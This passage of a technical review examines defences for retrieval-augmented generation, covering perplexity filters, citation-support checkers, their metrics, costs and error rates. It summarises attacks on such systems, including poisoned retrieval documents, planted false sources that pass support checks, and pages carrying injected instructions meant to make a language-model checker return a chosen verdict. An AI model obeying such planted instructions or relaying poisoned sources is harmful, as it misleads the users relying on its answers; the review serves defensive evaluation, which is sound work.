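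In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the fluent attack was stronger than the blocker attack. With Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, it produced vague answers to 92% of the questions, compared with 39% for an adapted version of the blocker attack. The blocker attack aims at refusals, and if those also count as successes, the figures are 93% and 72%. The fluent attack was less effective on some newer models, with 53% on Qwen3-4B, but there is no sign that fluency weakened it.

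These results come from small or old answering models. SilentRetrieval requires access to the internals of the search model, but the soft-failure attack and the basic version of PoisonedRAG do not, so an attacker without that access can still produce text that passes the filter by having a language model write it.

### Unusual wording and false claims

Qian also tested the false claim separately from the edits that improve a document's retrieval ranking. When a language model added the false claim to an otherwise unedited passage, the average perplexity was 26.1, slightly below the 28.4 of clean text. When Qian edited the passage for retrieval but left out the false claim, the average was 30.8. With both, it was 32.4. Most of the small increase over clean text therefore came from the edits for retrieval.

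One of Qian's planted documents, for example, attributes the song "Bohemian Rhapsody" to Elton John instead of Queen. A language model may assign the wrong name a somewhat lower probability than the right one, but averaging over the rest of the passage dilutes the effect. A windowed filter would be more sensitive to the name, but it would be just as sensitive to true statements that the scoring model rates as unlikely. These could include much of the information a RAG system retrieves documents for, such as news, prices and internal company data that were not in the scoring model's training data.

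The filter therefore detects an attack only if the attacker's method produces unusual wording. The unedited passage with the false claim looked most like clean text, but it reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions and succeeded on 14.7%. It was weak because it ranked low in the search results, which the perplexity filter does not affect.

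## How does a citation-support check work?

A citation-support check, unlike a perplexity filter, depends on what a document states, so it needs a standard for when a source supports a claim.

### "According to this source"

The usual standard is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues defined in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader of the source would accept it with "According to this source" placed in front. The reader may combine facts and do simple arithmetic. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes, although 25 does not appear in the passage.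 But the source must support everything in the sentence, and annotators had to reject a sentence that changed even a slight detail.

A citation-support check tests whether the source supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a sentence is factual, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures. If the passage wrongly gave 1953 as Harrison's year of birth, the sentence "George Harrison was 15" would be attributable but false. A true sentence still fails if the source doesn't contain the information. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend this strictness with the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer should come from the company's current documents, because what the model learned in training may be out of date.

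### Splitting the answer into claims

The simplest unit to check is the sentence. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, use it in ALCE, their benchmark for answers with citations. But one sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give an example from a news summary: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source mentioned the 15 years but not the arrest date. Their rule-based splitter left the sentence whole, so the check rejected the supported fact along with the unsupported one.

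Yu and colleagues have a language model split each sentence into separate claims. The model must keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", since dropping one can change what the claim means. It doesn't see the sources, so they can't influence how it words the claims.

Splitting sentences into individual facts is not always worthwhile. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small checking model, tested it on a benchmark that combines ten datasets. Sentences typically contained two to four facts, so splitting took two to four times as much computation, with no consistent gain in accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that their full procedure was much better than a single prompt at locating the unsupported words in an answer (an F1 score of 0.40 against 0.08), but only slightly better at judging the answer as a whole (0.78 against 0.73). The full procedure also reads the sources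 in sections, so splitting may not explain the whole difference. An operator who only wants to warn the reader could check whole sentences, but deleting bad claims requires knowing where they are.

Each claim must also make sense on its own. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators decide whether a sentence was understandable before showing them the source, which might have helped them guess the missing context. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a method in which a model replaces a pronoun or partial name only if the question or surrounding text contains the full form. If several readings remain possible, the model stops, which is sensible because a wrong guess would make the check test a claim that the answer never made.

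### Finding the cited text

The next step is to pair each claim with its citation. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a parser, a program that follows fixed rules. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Language models often cite this way, but if the citation belongs only to the last sentence, the check will wrongly report that the source fails to support the others.

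In a closed collection, the system already has the cited text (in ALCE, passages of 100 words). On the open web, the checker has to download the page, which may have changed or disappeared. Onweller and colleagues test whether the link works, whether the page is about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the facts in the claim. For research reports written by GPT-5.4, 93.7% of citations passed the topic test but only 47.7% passed the fact test. A checker that tested only the topic would accept many citations that don't support their claims.

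A long source may not fit into the scoring model, or the model may miss a detail in it. Yu and colleagues divide the text into windows of 25 sentences, each overlapping the next by 10, and check the claim against every window. If any window contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". If none contradicts it and at least one supports it, the label is "entailed". If none does either, the label is "baseless". A second pass then checks the claim against the full text, because a sentence elsewhere may change the meaning of the evidence found in a window. Windows of 15 sentences caused more false alarms, probably because they separated pieces of evidence that belonged together.

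Yu and colleagues, like Mulakkayala and colleagues, compare each claim with everything the system retrieved. A citation-support check has to use only the sources cited for that claim. Otherwise it would pass a claim that cites the wrong passage whenever the right one was also in the prompt.

### Three kinds of scorer

An entailment model takes the source as its premise and the claim as its hypothesis. ALCE uses TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model that outputs 1 if the source implies the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Other entailment models distinguish a claim that the source contradicts from one that it doesn't address.

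A small checker can do the same job if its training data resembles the task. The largest MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters. For part of its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which two sentences support a fact only when combined. Removing one of them leaves a similar document that doesn't support the fact, so the model has to learn to combine evidence. The model outputs a score, and a claim that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. It doesn't distinguish contradiction from missing evidence or explain its scores.

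A general language model can also do the scoring if it receives a rubric, which is a written set of criteria. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, ask for separate scores for relevance and factual support, with a short explanation. One of their test claims describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The correct output is 1 for relevance and 0 for support. Mulakkayala and colleagues get a finer score from a language model by using the probabilities it assigns to answering "Yes" and "No":

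P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The score is not a calibrated probability, so it doesn't mean that three out of four claims with that score are supported.

*MiniCheck* compares the cost of running different scorers on its test set of about 13,000 claims.

| Scorer | Example | Output | Cost of the test set (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
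| Entailment model | T5-NLI-Mixed, 11 billion parameters | Entailed or not | $7.39 |
| Small trained checker | MiniCheck-FT5, 770 million parameters | Score, with a threshold of 0.5 | $0.24 |
| General language model | GPT-4 | Supported or not, with reasons if requested | $107 |

These costs add up because an answer can contain many facts. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41 facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. At the rates in the table, that would cost between $1.07 and $1.69 with GPT-4, and less than half a cent with MiniCheck. A citation-support check needs fewer comparisons because it tests each claim only against the sources cited for it.

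GPT-4 was expensive, but models now vary widely in price. Leung and colleagues compared eight language models at June 2026 prices. GPT-OSS-120B was the cheapest per decision. GPT-5-mini cost about twice as much as GPT-OSS-120B, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 49 times as much. The more expensive models were not consistently more accurate.

### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE summarises the results for an answer in two numbers. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. (Citation recall is unrelated to the recall of a detector.)

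Let φ(premise, hypothesis) be the entailment model's output. For a sentence s that cites a set of passages C:

- The citation recall of s is 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is "irrelevant" if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages in C, s) = 1. In other words, it can't support the sentence alone and the others don't need it.
- The citation precision of c is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

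In an invented example, an answer about a lighthouse has three sentences and four citations. Passage 1 gives the year the lighthouse was built (1874) and its height (31 metres). Passage 2 gives its opening hours. Passage 3 gives the year the light became automatic (1962), but not how far away it is visible.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse was built in 1874. | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 for passage 1, 0 for passage 2 |
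| It is 31 metres tall. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its light became automatic in 1962 and is visible for 20 miles. | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |

Passage 2 is irrelevant to the first sentence because it doesn't contain the date and passage 1 supports the sentence on its own. If passage 2 had also contained the date, both citations would have counted, since Gao and colleagues don't penalise an extra source that supports the sentence.

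The scores depend on how the checker splits the answer. If it split the third sentence into two claims that both cite passage 3, the claim about automation would pass and the one about visibility would fail. Citation recall would rise to 3/4 (75%) and citation precision to 3/5 (60%), even though the answer is the same, so scores from studies that split answers differently are not directly comparable.

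A system can also get nearly perfect scores by copying the first retrieved passage and citing it, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. Gao and colleagues therefore measure correctness and fluency separately.

### Claims that need two sources

Suppose the answer also states that this lighthouse is taller than another, and cites one passage for each height. Neither passage alone supports the comparison, but ALCE joins them before checking, so the sentence passes. Both citations count as precise because removing either would leave the sentence unsupported.

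MiniCheck scores a claim against each document separately and uses the highest score, so it should reject the comparison, which no single document supports. It could check the claim against the documents joined together, but none of the datasets in its benchmark required this.

The same problem can arise within one source. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an answer states that verified new users can get one seven-day extension of a free trial. The evidence is spread across three sentences of the retrieved text, so no two-sentence window contains all of it. Every window therefore gives the result "baseless", and only the pass over the full text finds the support.

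### Partial support

The third sentence about the lighthouse is half right, but ALCE gives both the sentence and its citation a score of 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment model can't detect partial support, which lowers citation precision. Their human annotators could mark a citation as partially supporting a sentence, and that citation counted as precise if all the citations together supported the whole sentence.

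Leung and colleagues treat a half-right claim more leniently than ALCE does. Their rubric requires a yes or no, but in 29% of the cases where their six labelling models disagreed, at least one model gave a score of 0.5. They count 0.5 or more as a pass, so a claim that fails in ALCE could pass in their check. The formula for citation precision can matter as much as the choice of model. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a precision of 40% for one GPT-3.5 system under ALCE's definition and 72% under its own.

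### Sentences with nothing to check

Some sentences make no claim about the subject, such as "I'm happy to help" or "this comes from [2]". An entailment model would probably score the second one 0, because passage 2 is unlikely to mention the answer that cites it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, a claim extractor that looks for such sentences first. It discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and rewrites partly verifiable ones to keep only the verifiable part.

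If a checker discards a sentence such as "this comes from [2]", it could also discard the only citation for the previous sentence. The checker should therefore move the citation to that previous sentence and test whether passage 2 supports the sentence.

### From scores to action

An operator needs a rule for combining the results for each claim into a verdict on the whole answer. Yu and colleagues flag an answer if any claim fails. Under this rule, a failed claim can't be outweighed by claims that pass, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag 37% of fully supported answers with nine claims. The rule would also pass an answer with no claims, because nothing in it can fail.

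The system can then delete the failed claims, mark them for the reader, rewrite them, or generate a new answer. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared several repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Their checker rejected 3,014 of the 7,926 claims. Deleting those claims left 64.3% of the original text on average, while having a language model rewrite them left 80.1%. Three language models then judged the results, and all three found unsupported content in the fewest answers after deletion. Their estimates of the improvement ranged from 4 to 39 percentage points.

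The researchers also tried replacing a failed claim with the most similar text from the source. In one case, this replaced a description of a restaurant's ambiance with a supported but unrelated complaint about its menu. Repairs also changed 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that human annotators had considered free of errors. Marking doubtful claims instead of replacing them would avoid this damage, but readers would have to decide what to believe.

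Regenerating an answer can improve its citations without making it more correct. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that writes a first answer, checks which passages contain useful evidence, and merges the resulting statements and citations into a final answer. Gao and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the system kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, average citation recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, but correctness barely changed, going from 40.4% to 40.2%. Part of the gain in recall was an artefact of choosing answers by that same score. On the answers that people also rated, automatically measured citation recall rose by 8.6 points, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6.

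### Repairing the citation

Sometimes a claim is correct and only its citation is wrong. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) examined the unverifiable facts in one commercial model's answers and found that about 80% had support in another retrieved document. Deleting those facts would have removed correct information.

CiteFix splits the answer at its citation markers and compares each piece with all the retrieved documents. If a piece had two citations, CiteFix replaces them with the two most similar documents. The simplest version measures similarity by counting shared words. A better version also gives some weight to how well the document matches the question:

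similarity = 0.8 × word overlap + 0.2 × retrieval score

This formula raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% relative to the original system, and the repair took about 0.015 seconds per piece. Having a language model choose the source took about 1.6 seconds and gave a smaller improvement (7%). However, the test had only 50 questions, and the word-overlap formula made the citations worse for another model that already cited well.

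This kind of repair always keeps the same number of citations, so it can't flag a claim that no document supports. If the answer said the lighthouse was built in 1847, CiteFix would still cite passage 1 as the best match because it contains every other word of the sentence, even though it gives the year as 1874. A reader who only glanced at the source might then trust the false date more than before.

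The passage most similar to a sentence often fails to support it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the ASQA questions without any documents, then cited the closest of 100 retrieved passages for each sentence. Citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model wrote from the passages. This is a harder test than CiteFix's, because the answers CiteFix works with come from the retrieved documents.

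RARR, a method from 2023, searches the web for evidence and can revise the claim as well as the citation. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that RARR assumes real evidence for the claim exists. A safer repair would run the support check again on the new citation and remove the citation if no source passes. Mulakkayala and colleagues use a similar safeguard for rewritten claims, rejecting any that contain a number, date or name missing from the source or that fail a second support check. Of the 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 passed.

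## How often are support checkers right on honest answers?

A support checker can wrongly reject a good citation or wrongly accept a bad one. Most of the answers it checks in ordinary use involve no attack, so an operator will mainly notice the good citations it rejects. If it rejects too many, the operator will probably switch it off.

### Eight language models and one report

In July 2026, Leung and colleagues published a test of eight language models as citation checkers. They generated overviews of 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, with cited web sources, and combined them into one long report. They then introduced errors, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and links to unrelated pages, into about 60% of the claims. But they also write that they left most claims unaltered, so the share is uncertain. Each model scored all 624 claim–source pairs in the report for relevance and factual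 support.

The many planted errors make this text unlike ordinary text. But according to the reference labels, the source supported the claim in 18.4% of pairs, or about 115, so the test also shows how the models judge good citations.

In the table, F1 combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that the model accepts. Cohen's κ measures agreement with the reference labels beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement).

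| Model | Cost per decision (cheapest = 1) | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: κ | Factual support: F1 | Factual support: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
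| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

Leung and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't require the most expensive model. The relevance results clearly support this, since GPT-5-mini scored highest at about 4% of the cost of Opus. Opus scored highest on factual support, but the 95% confidence intervals of all eight models overlap. Those intervals are wide because only about 115 pairs had support, so Opus could still be moderately better. It is unlikely to be much better than every cheap model, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored within 0.03 of it.

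How often a checker rejects good citations matters more to an operator than its F1 score. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini have similar F1 scores for factual support, but GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the good citations and GPT-5.4-mini only 18%. The other six models fell in between. Calculating from the published scores shows that GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 2% of the bad citations and GPT-5.4-mini about 14%. If these rates carried over to 1,000 citations, 900 of them good, GPT-OSS-120B would reject 423 good citations and 98 bad ones, while GPT-5.4-mini would reject 165 good and 86 bad. Most operators would prefer GPT-5.4-mini, although its κ is slightly lower.

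### What the reference labels can show

A council of six language models produced the initial labels. A human reviewer then checked all 1,248 and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. The reviewer could also overrule a unanimous council, but was probably less likely to look for a mistake when all six models agreed. The scores may therefore partly measure how closely a checker resembles other language models. There was only one reviewer, so there is also no measure of how often two people would agree.

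GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, which have the best scores for relevance and factual support respectively, were both members of the council. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't explain their findings on cost, citing the disputed cases, where a human reviewer decided the label. In those cases, GPT-5-mini still had the best relevance score, but Opus scored 0.672 on factual support, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.780. Individual council members matched the reviewer on only 43% to 67% of the disputed support verdicts.

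Another weakness of the relevance scores is that the instructions asked whether the source provides supporting information, which overlaps with the question about factual support. The council often disagreed about sources that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim, and all eight tested models accepted fewer sources as relevant than the reviewer did.

### Claims labelled by people

LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark that combines 11 human-labelled datasets, with 29,320 claims in its test set. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Random guessing would score 50%.

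Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.5% for a system that combines three commercial language models. That was level with nimble-v4-max, the best model on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they finalized it before running the test and published its verdict on every claim. Progress has been slow. About a year earlier, *HalluGuard* (2025) listed Qwen3-32B, a general open model, at 77.6%. The 79.5% figure is uncertain by about one point either way, so small differences in rank mean little.

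Hobbs and Hinson also give the two error rates separately. One of their three models, Reader A, wrongly rejected 11% of supported claims when used alone, and the combined system rejected 18%. If errors were independent and one rejected claim were enough to flag an answer, Reader A would flag about 65% of fully supported answers with nine claims, and the combined system about 83%.

Other human-labelled sets show even larger differences between checkers. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five checkers on 208 claim–passage pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The paper also cites the earlier benchmark AttributionBench as evidence that the task is hard even for strong models. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their checker with the human labels in RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which annotators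 marked the unsupported words.

| Checker | Test set | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | LLM-AggreFact | 11% | 33% |
| GauntletScore (three models) | LLM-AggreFact | 18% | 23% |
| AttrScore-3B | SciFact | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | SciFact | 54% | 8% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | SciFact | 75% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | RAGTruth | 27% | 14% |

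The rates from different sets are not comparable, and the RAGTruth figures need particular caution because they cover only answers that another detector had already flagged and the original labels are incomplete. Yu and colleagues report that when two annotators independently rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Some of the 27% may therefore be unsupported claims that the first annotators missed.

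Yu and colleagues tested several detectors on the new labels for those 408 answers. A commercial checker from Vectara raised no false alarms but found only 27% of the answers with unsupported content. Their own method found 72%, and 84.5% of its flags were correct. When GLM-4.7 replaced GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the method found 98%, and 81% of its flags were correct. On a larger set that they relabelled themselves, GLM-4.7 found 99%, but only 66% of its flags were correct.

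### How the threshold trades one error for the other

The three SciFact checkers in the table separate good citations from bad ones about equally well, with AUCs between 0.87 and 0.90. They reject such different shares of good citations mainly because their default thresholds differ. The choice of checker can therefore change the result of an audit. When Goo and colleagues ran all five of their checkers on the same answers from AI research assistants, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. They attribute most of the increase to strict checkers rejecting good citations.

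Mulakkayala and colleagues tried several thresholds with one checker. The percentages below follow from their counts for 5,715 supported and 1,206 unsupported claims.

| Minimum score to accept a claim | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 39% | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 accepts 451 more supported claims and 83 more unsupported ones. Raising it to 0.90 instead rejects 63 more unsupported claims, but also 668 more supported ones. Many supported claims score below 0.10, so the checker rejects them at every threshold in this range.

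The same threshold may also not suit every task. At a threshold of 0.50, the checker rejected 34% of claims in summaries but 50% of claims in answers to questions. Its median score was 0.97 for summaries and 0.56 for answers, so a small change in the threshold could affect far more claims in answers than in summaries.

Goo and colleagues describe a way to choose the threshold from human-labelled examples. The operator collects n unsupported citations, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold to the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the share of unsupported citations the operator is willing to miss. The system then flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 99 examples, so the rule has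 at least a 90% chance of catching it. This guarantee holds only if new unsupported citations are like the labelled ones, and it doesn't limit how many supported citations the rule flags.

### The case against a yes-or-no label

A threshold still labels every claim as either supported or unsupported. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that this kind of yes-or-no check misjudges many citations. It looks only at the cited passage, so a science-fiction film script that explains inertia would pass even if the search had also returned a physics textbook. A passage that supports half a sentence would fail, even if nothing better was available and the reader would be worse off without a citation.

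Some sentences shouldn't have a citation. Xu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from four language models, and annotators judged that 13% of the statements repeated the question, followed from earlier sentences or came from the model's own knowledge. ALCE, the benchmark from Gao and colleagues, scores any sentence without a citation as a failure.

The annotators rated the citations for the remaining statements from 1 to 5. They gave 62% the top rating and 10% the lowest, and the rest fell in between. ALCE's yes-or-no measure correlated at 0.41 with these ratings, while Xu and colleagues' measure reached 0.73. Their measure uses GPT-4o to list the changes that would improve a citation, then rates the citation on that basis.

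This comparison probably overstates the harm done by the yes-or-no label. ALCE's measure relies on an older and weaker model, and another existing measure reached 0.61 with GPT-4o. The annotators also followed rating guidelines written for CiteEval, which gives CiteEval's measure an advantage.

Partial support is common enough to matter. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers, apparently with a language model as the checker. It classed 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A yes-or-no check could therefore report 15.9% of these citations as unsupported if it accepts partial support, or 62.6% if it doesn't. A defence still has to decide whether to show each claim, but a separate label for partial support would let the operator show partly supported claims with a warning instead of deleting them.

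### Where checkers go wrong

Checkers catch crude errors more reliably than subtle ones. In Leung and colleagues' test, the eight models rejected nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth, but accepted about 14% of the subtlest edits, which included understated numbers, facts credited to the wrong person and claims that mixed true and false elements.

To catch wrong numbers and dates, Hobbs and Hinson included a rule that compares the figures in the claim with those in the source. It caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. Each is just under 0.5% of its group, so the rule makes little difference to overall balanced accuracy. On honest answers, where most claims are supported, it would do more harm than good. A strict comparison would also reject claims that rely on the simple arithmetic that Rashkin and colleagues' standard allows.

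Negative claims are easy to check when the source states the opposite, but claims that something doesn't exist are harder. If an answer states that a law sets no deadline, the law may contain no sentence to cite. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a checker for legal answers, lists such claims as a known weakness. The checker otherwise did fairly well on 148 claims labelled by two people with legal training. It caught 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80% of its flags were correct. These figures exclude any claims the system lost when splitting up the answer.

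Accuracy is lower on long sources. Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, though the two groups come from different datasets, so length may not be the only cause. Long claims are also a problem. On full news articles paired with summaries of several sentences, Reader A caught only 21 of 57 faulty summaries, while the combined system caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson attribute much of this gain to the combined system checking each summary one sentence at a time, which exposes a single wrong detail in a mostly correct text. AI agents did this error analysis, and no person checked it.

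Checkers that read the source in windows can miss evidence scattered across it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, about 77% of flags were correct with windows of 25 sentences, but only 64% to 68% with windows of 15. They added a second pass over the whole source, partly to recover scattered evidence. It found more of the faulty answers, but a slightly smaller share of its flags were correct, so there is little sign that it reduced false alarms overall.

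Support checkers get some of their worst results on specialist text. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to expert-written questions, GauntletScore accepted 60.5% of supported claims and caught 59.5% of unsupported ones, which is not much better than guessing. The leading models on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard all scored between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA. Because such different systems score similarly low, the dataset's labels may be part of the problem.

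Loose paraphrase also causes false alarms. In a set of one-sentence news summaries that heavily reword the article, GauntletScore accepted only 65% of supported claims, while Reader A accepted 77%. On supported claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted 71% and Reader A accepted 88%. GauntletScore often rejected Wikipedia claims that paraphrased the source fairly or added one trivial detail.

There is less evidence on hedged phrasing. The correct verdict depends on whether the hedge is in the source or the claim. A source stating that a drug causes headaches supports the claim that it may cause them, but a source stating only that it may cause them doesn't support the claim that it does. Leung and colleagues' 19 kinds of edit include exaggeration and overgeneralisation, but not the removal of a word such as "may". Hedged phrasing also affects the Trust Index, a combined score covered in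 a later section.

### Citations in deployed search assistants

Recent audits of deployed assistants do most of their checking automatically, so the checkers' errors affect their results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, come closest to a human audit. In September 2026 they sent 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One Overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

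The verdicts came from HallOumi, an open checker, and Agnoli and colleagues corrected the total using 100 statements that people had also coded. HallOumi agreed with the human coders on 81 of these, and in 16 of the other 19 it missed support that the coders found. The correction is therefore large and rests on a small sample, so the true rate could differ considerably from 43%. GPT-4.1 graded the accuracy of the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and this accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the Overviews.

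Rates of unsupported claims vary widely across other services. Agnoli and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 11% of claims unsupported in Google's Overviews on non-medical questions. Wu and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), found about 30% for GPT-4o with web search. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an assistant that draws on Reddit posts. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims and a general language model flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. Both checkers found the highest rate in answers about finance, so comparisons between topics may be more reliable than the totals.

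The chance that a flag is correct depends on what share of citations are actually unsupported. With Reader A's error rates, about 82% of flags would be correct if 43% of citations were unsupported, but only about 43% would be correct if 11% were.

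## What does a support check do when the source itself is false?

Suppose the lighthouse from the earlier example was built in 1874, and someone publishes a page giving the year as 1847. The search returns the page, and the model answers "The lighthouse was built in 1847" and cites it. The support check compares the sentence with the planted page and passes it because the years match. Under ALCE's definitions, the sentence gets a citation recall of 1 and its citation a precision of 1, which are the highest possible scores.

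A support check works as designed when it passes a claim backed by a false source, because it doesn't test whether the claim is true. A planted page may even score higher than a genuine one, because the attacker can put the whole claim in one plain sentence, while genuine evidence is often spread over several.

Wrong answers with other kinds of bad citation are easier to catch.

| Case | Citation given for "built in 1847" | Does the check catch it? | Reason |
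|---|---|---|---|
| False source, cited faithfully | The planted page | No | The page contains the claim |
| Honest source, cited for something it doesn't say | An encyclopaedia entry that gives 1874 | Usually | The entry contradicts the claim |
| Source that doesn't exist | A page that nobody has published | Yes | There is no text to support the claim |

In the second case, the result depends on the scorer. The checkers compared earlier accepted between 3% and 46% of unsupported claims on human-labelled sets. In the third case, the system can reject the citation before any scorer runs, because the link or passage number doesn't match any source. But on the open web, a dead link may belong to a real page that has moved.

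If the search returns both the planted page and the encyclopaedia entry, the model could give either year, cite the matching page, and pass the support check. Comparing each claim with everything retrieved, as Yu and colleagues do, would reveal the conflict, but their method would provisionally label both years "contradicted", including the correct one.

### Can the checker itself be fooled?

Most research on this question concerns automated fact-checkers, which search for evidence about a claim and then label it as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. The labelling step closely resembles a support check. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) sorts the attacks by whether the attacker changes the claim, the evidence, or both as a matching pair.

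Of the attacks counted, 38 alter the claim: 22 change characters or words, for example with typos or lookalike letters, and 16 generate whole sentences. Rewriting claims as casual conversation reduced one search component's recall from 90% to 72.2%. Another attack, SubsetNum, led to wrong verdicts more than 80% of the time on average across the systems tested. Such attacks date back at least to FEVER 2.0, a 2019 competition in which some teams built fact-checkers and others wrote claims to break them. Altered claims are probably less of a threat to a citation-support check, because the answering model words the claims. An attacker could plant a document with awkward wording and hope that the model copies it, but the model may well rephrase it.

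A further 13 attacks add or change evidence. In one experiment, a fact-checker's accuracy fell as the attacker added more fabricated documents, and claims that the genuine documents could neither support nor refute were especially vulnerable. A support check that reads only the cited page already passes a claim that a planted page supports, so the attacker doesn't need to plant more evidence. But if an operator wants to know whether the claim is true and has the checker search for other documents, that search can also return planted pages, just as the answering model's did.

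Checkers built on general language models are also exposed to injected instructions. The cited page is part of the checker's prompt, so a planted page could include an instruction to return a particular verdict. A checker that follows the instruction can pass a claim that the page doesn't support at all. An entailment model is trained only to output a label, so instructions should have less effect on it, although unusual text might still cause it to give the wrong label.

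### False evidence among honest evidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, tested instructions and false evidence as attacks on language models acting as fact-checkers. They took 100 claims from each of four sets covering general knowledge, science, climate and health. With clean evidence, the fact-checker had judged half of the claims supported and half refuted. They then planted one to five passages per claim in the retrieval collection. ADMIT's passages are fluent, false reports that a language model wrote without access to the target system. An attack succeeded only if it reversed the verdict, so a change to "not enough information" didn't count.

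The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four sets. The search returned ten passages, which left room for at least five genuine ones.

| Fact-checking model | One false passage | Five false passages | One passage with an instruction | Five passages with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21–48% | 59–82% | 6–18% | 5–11% |
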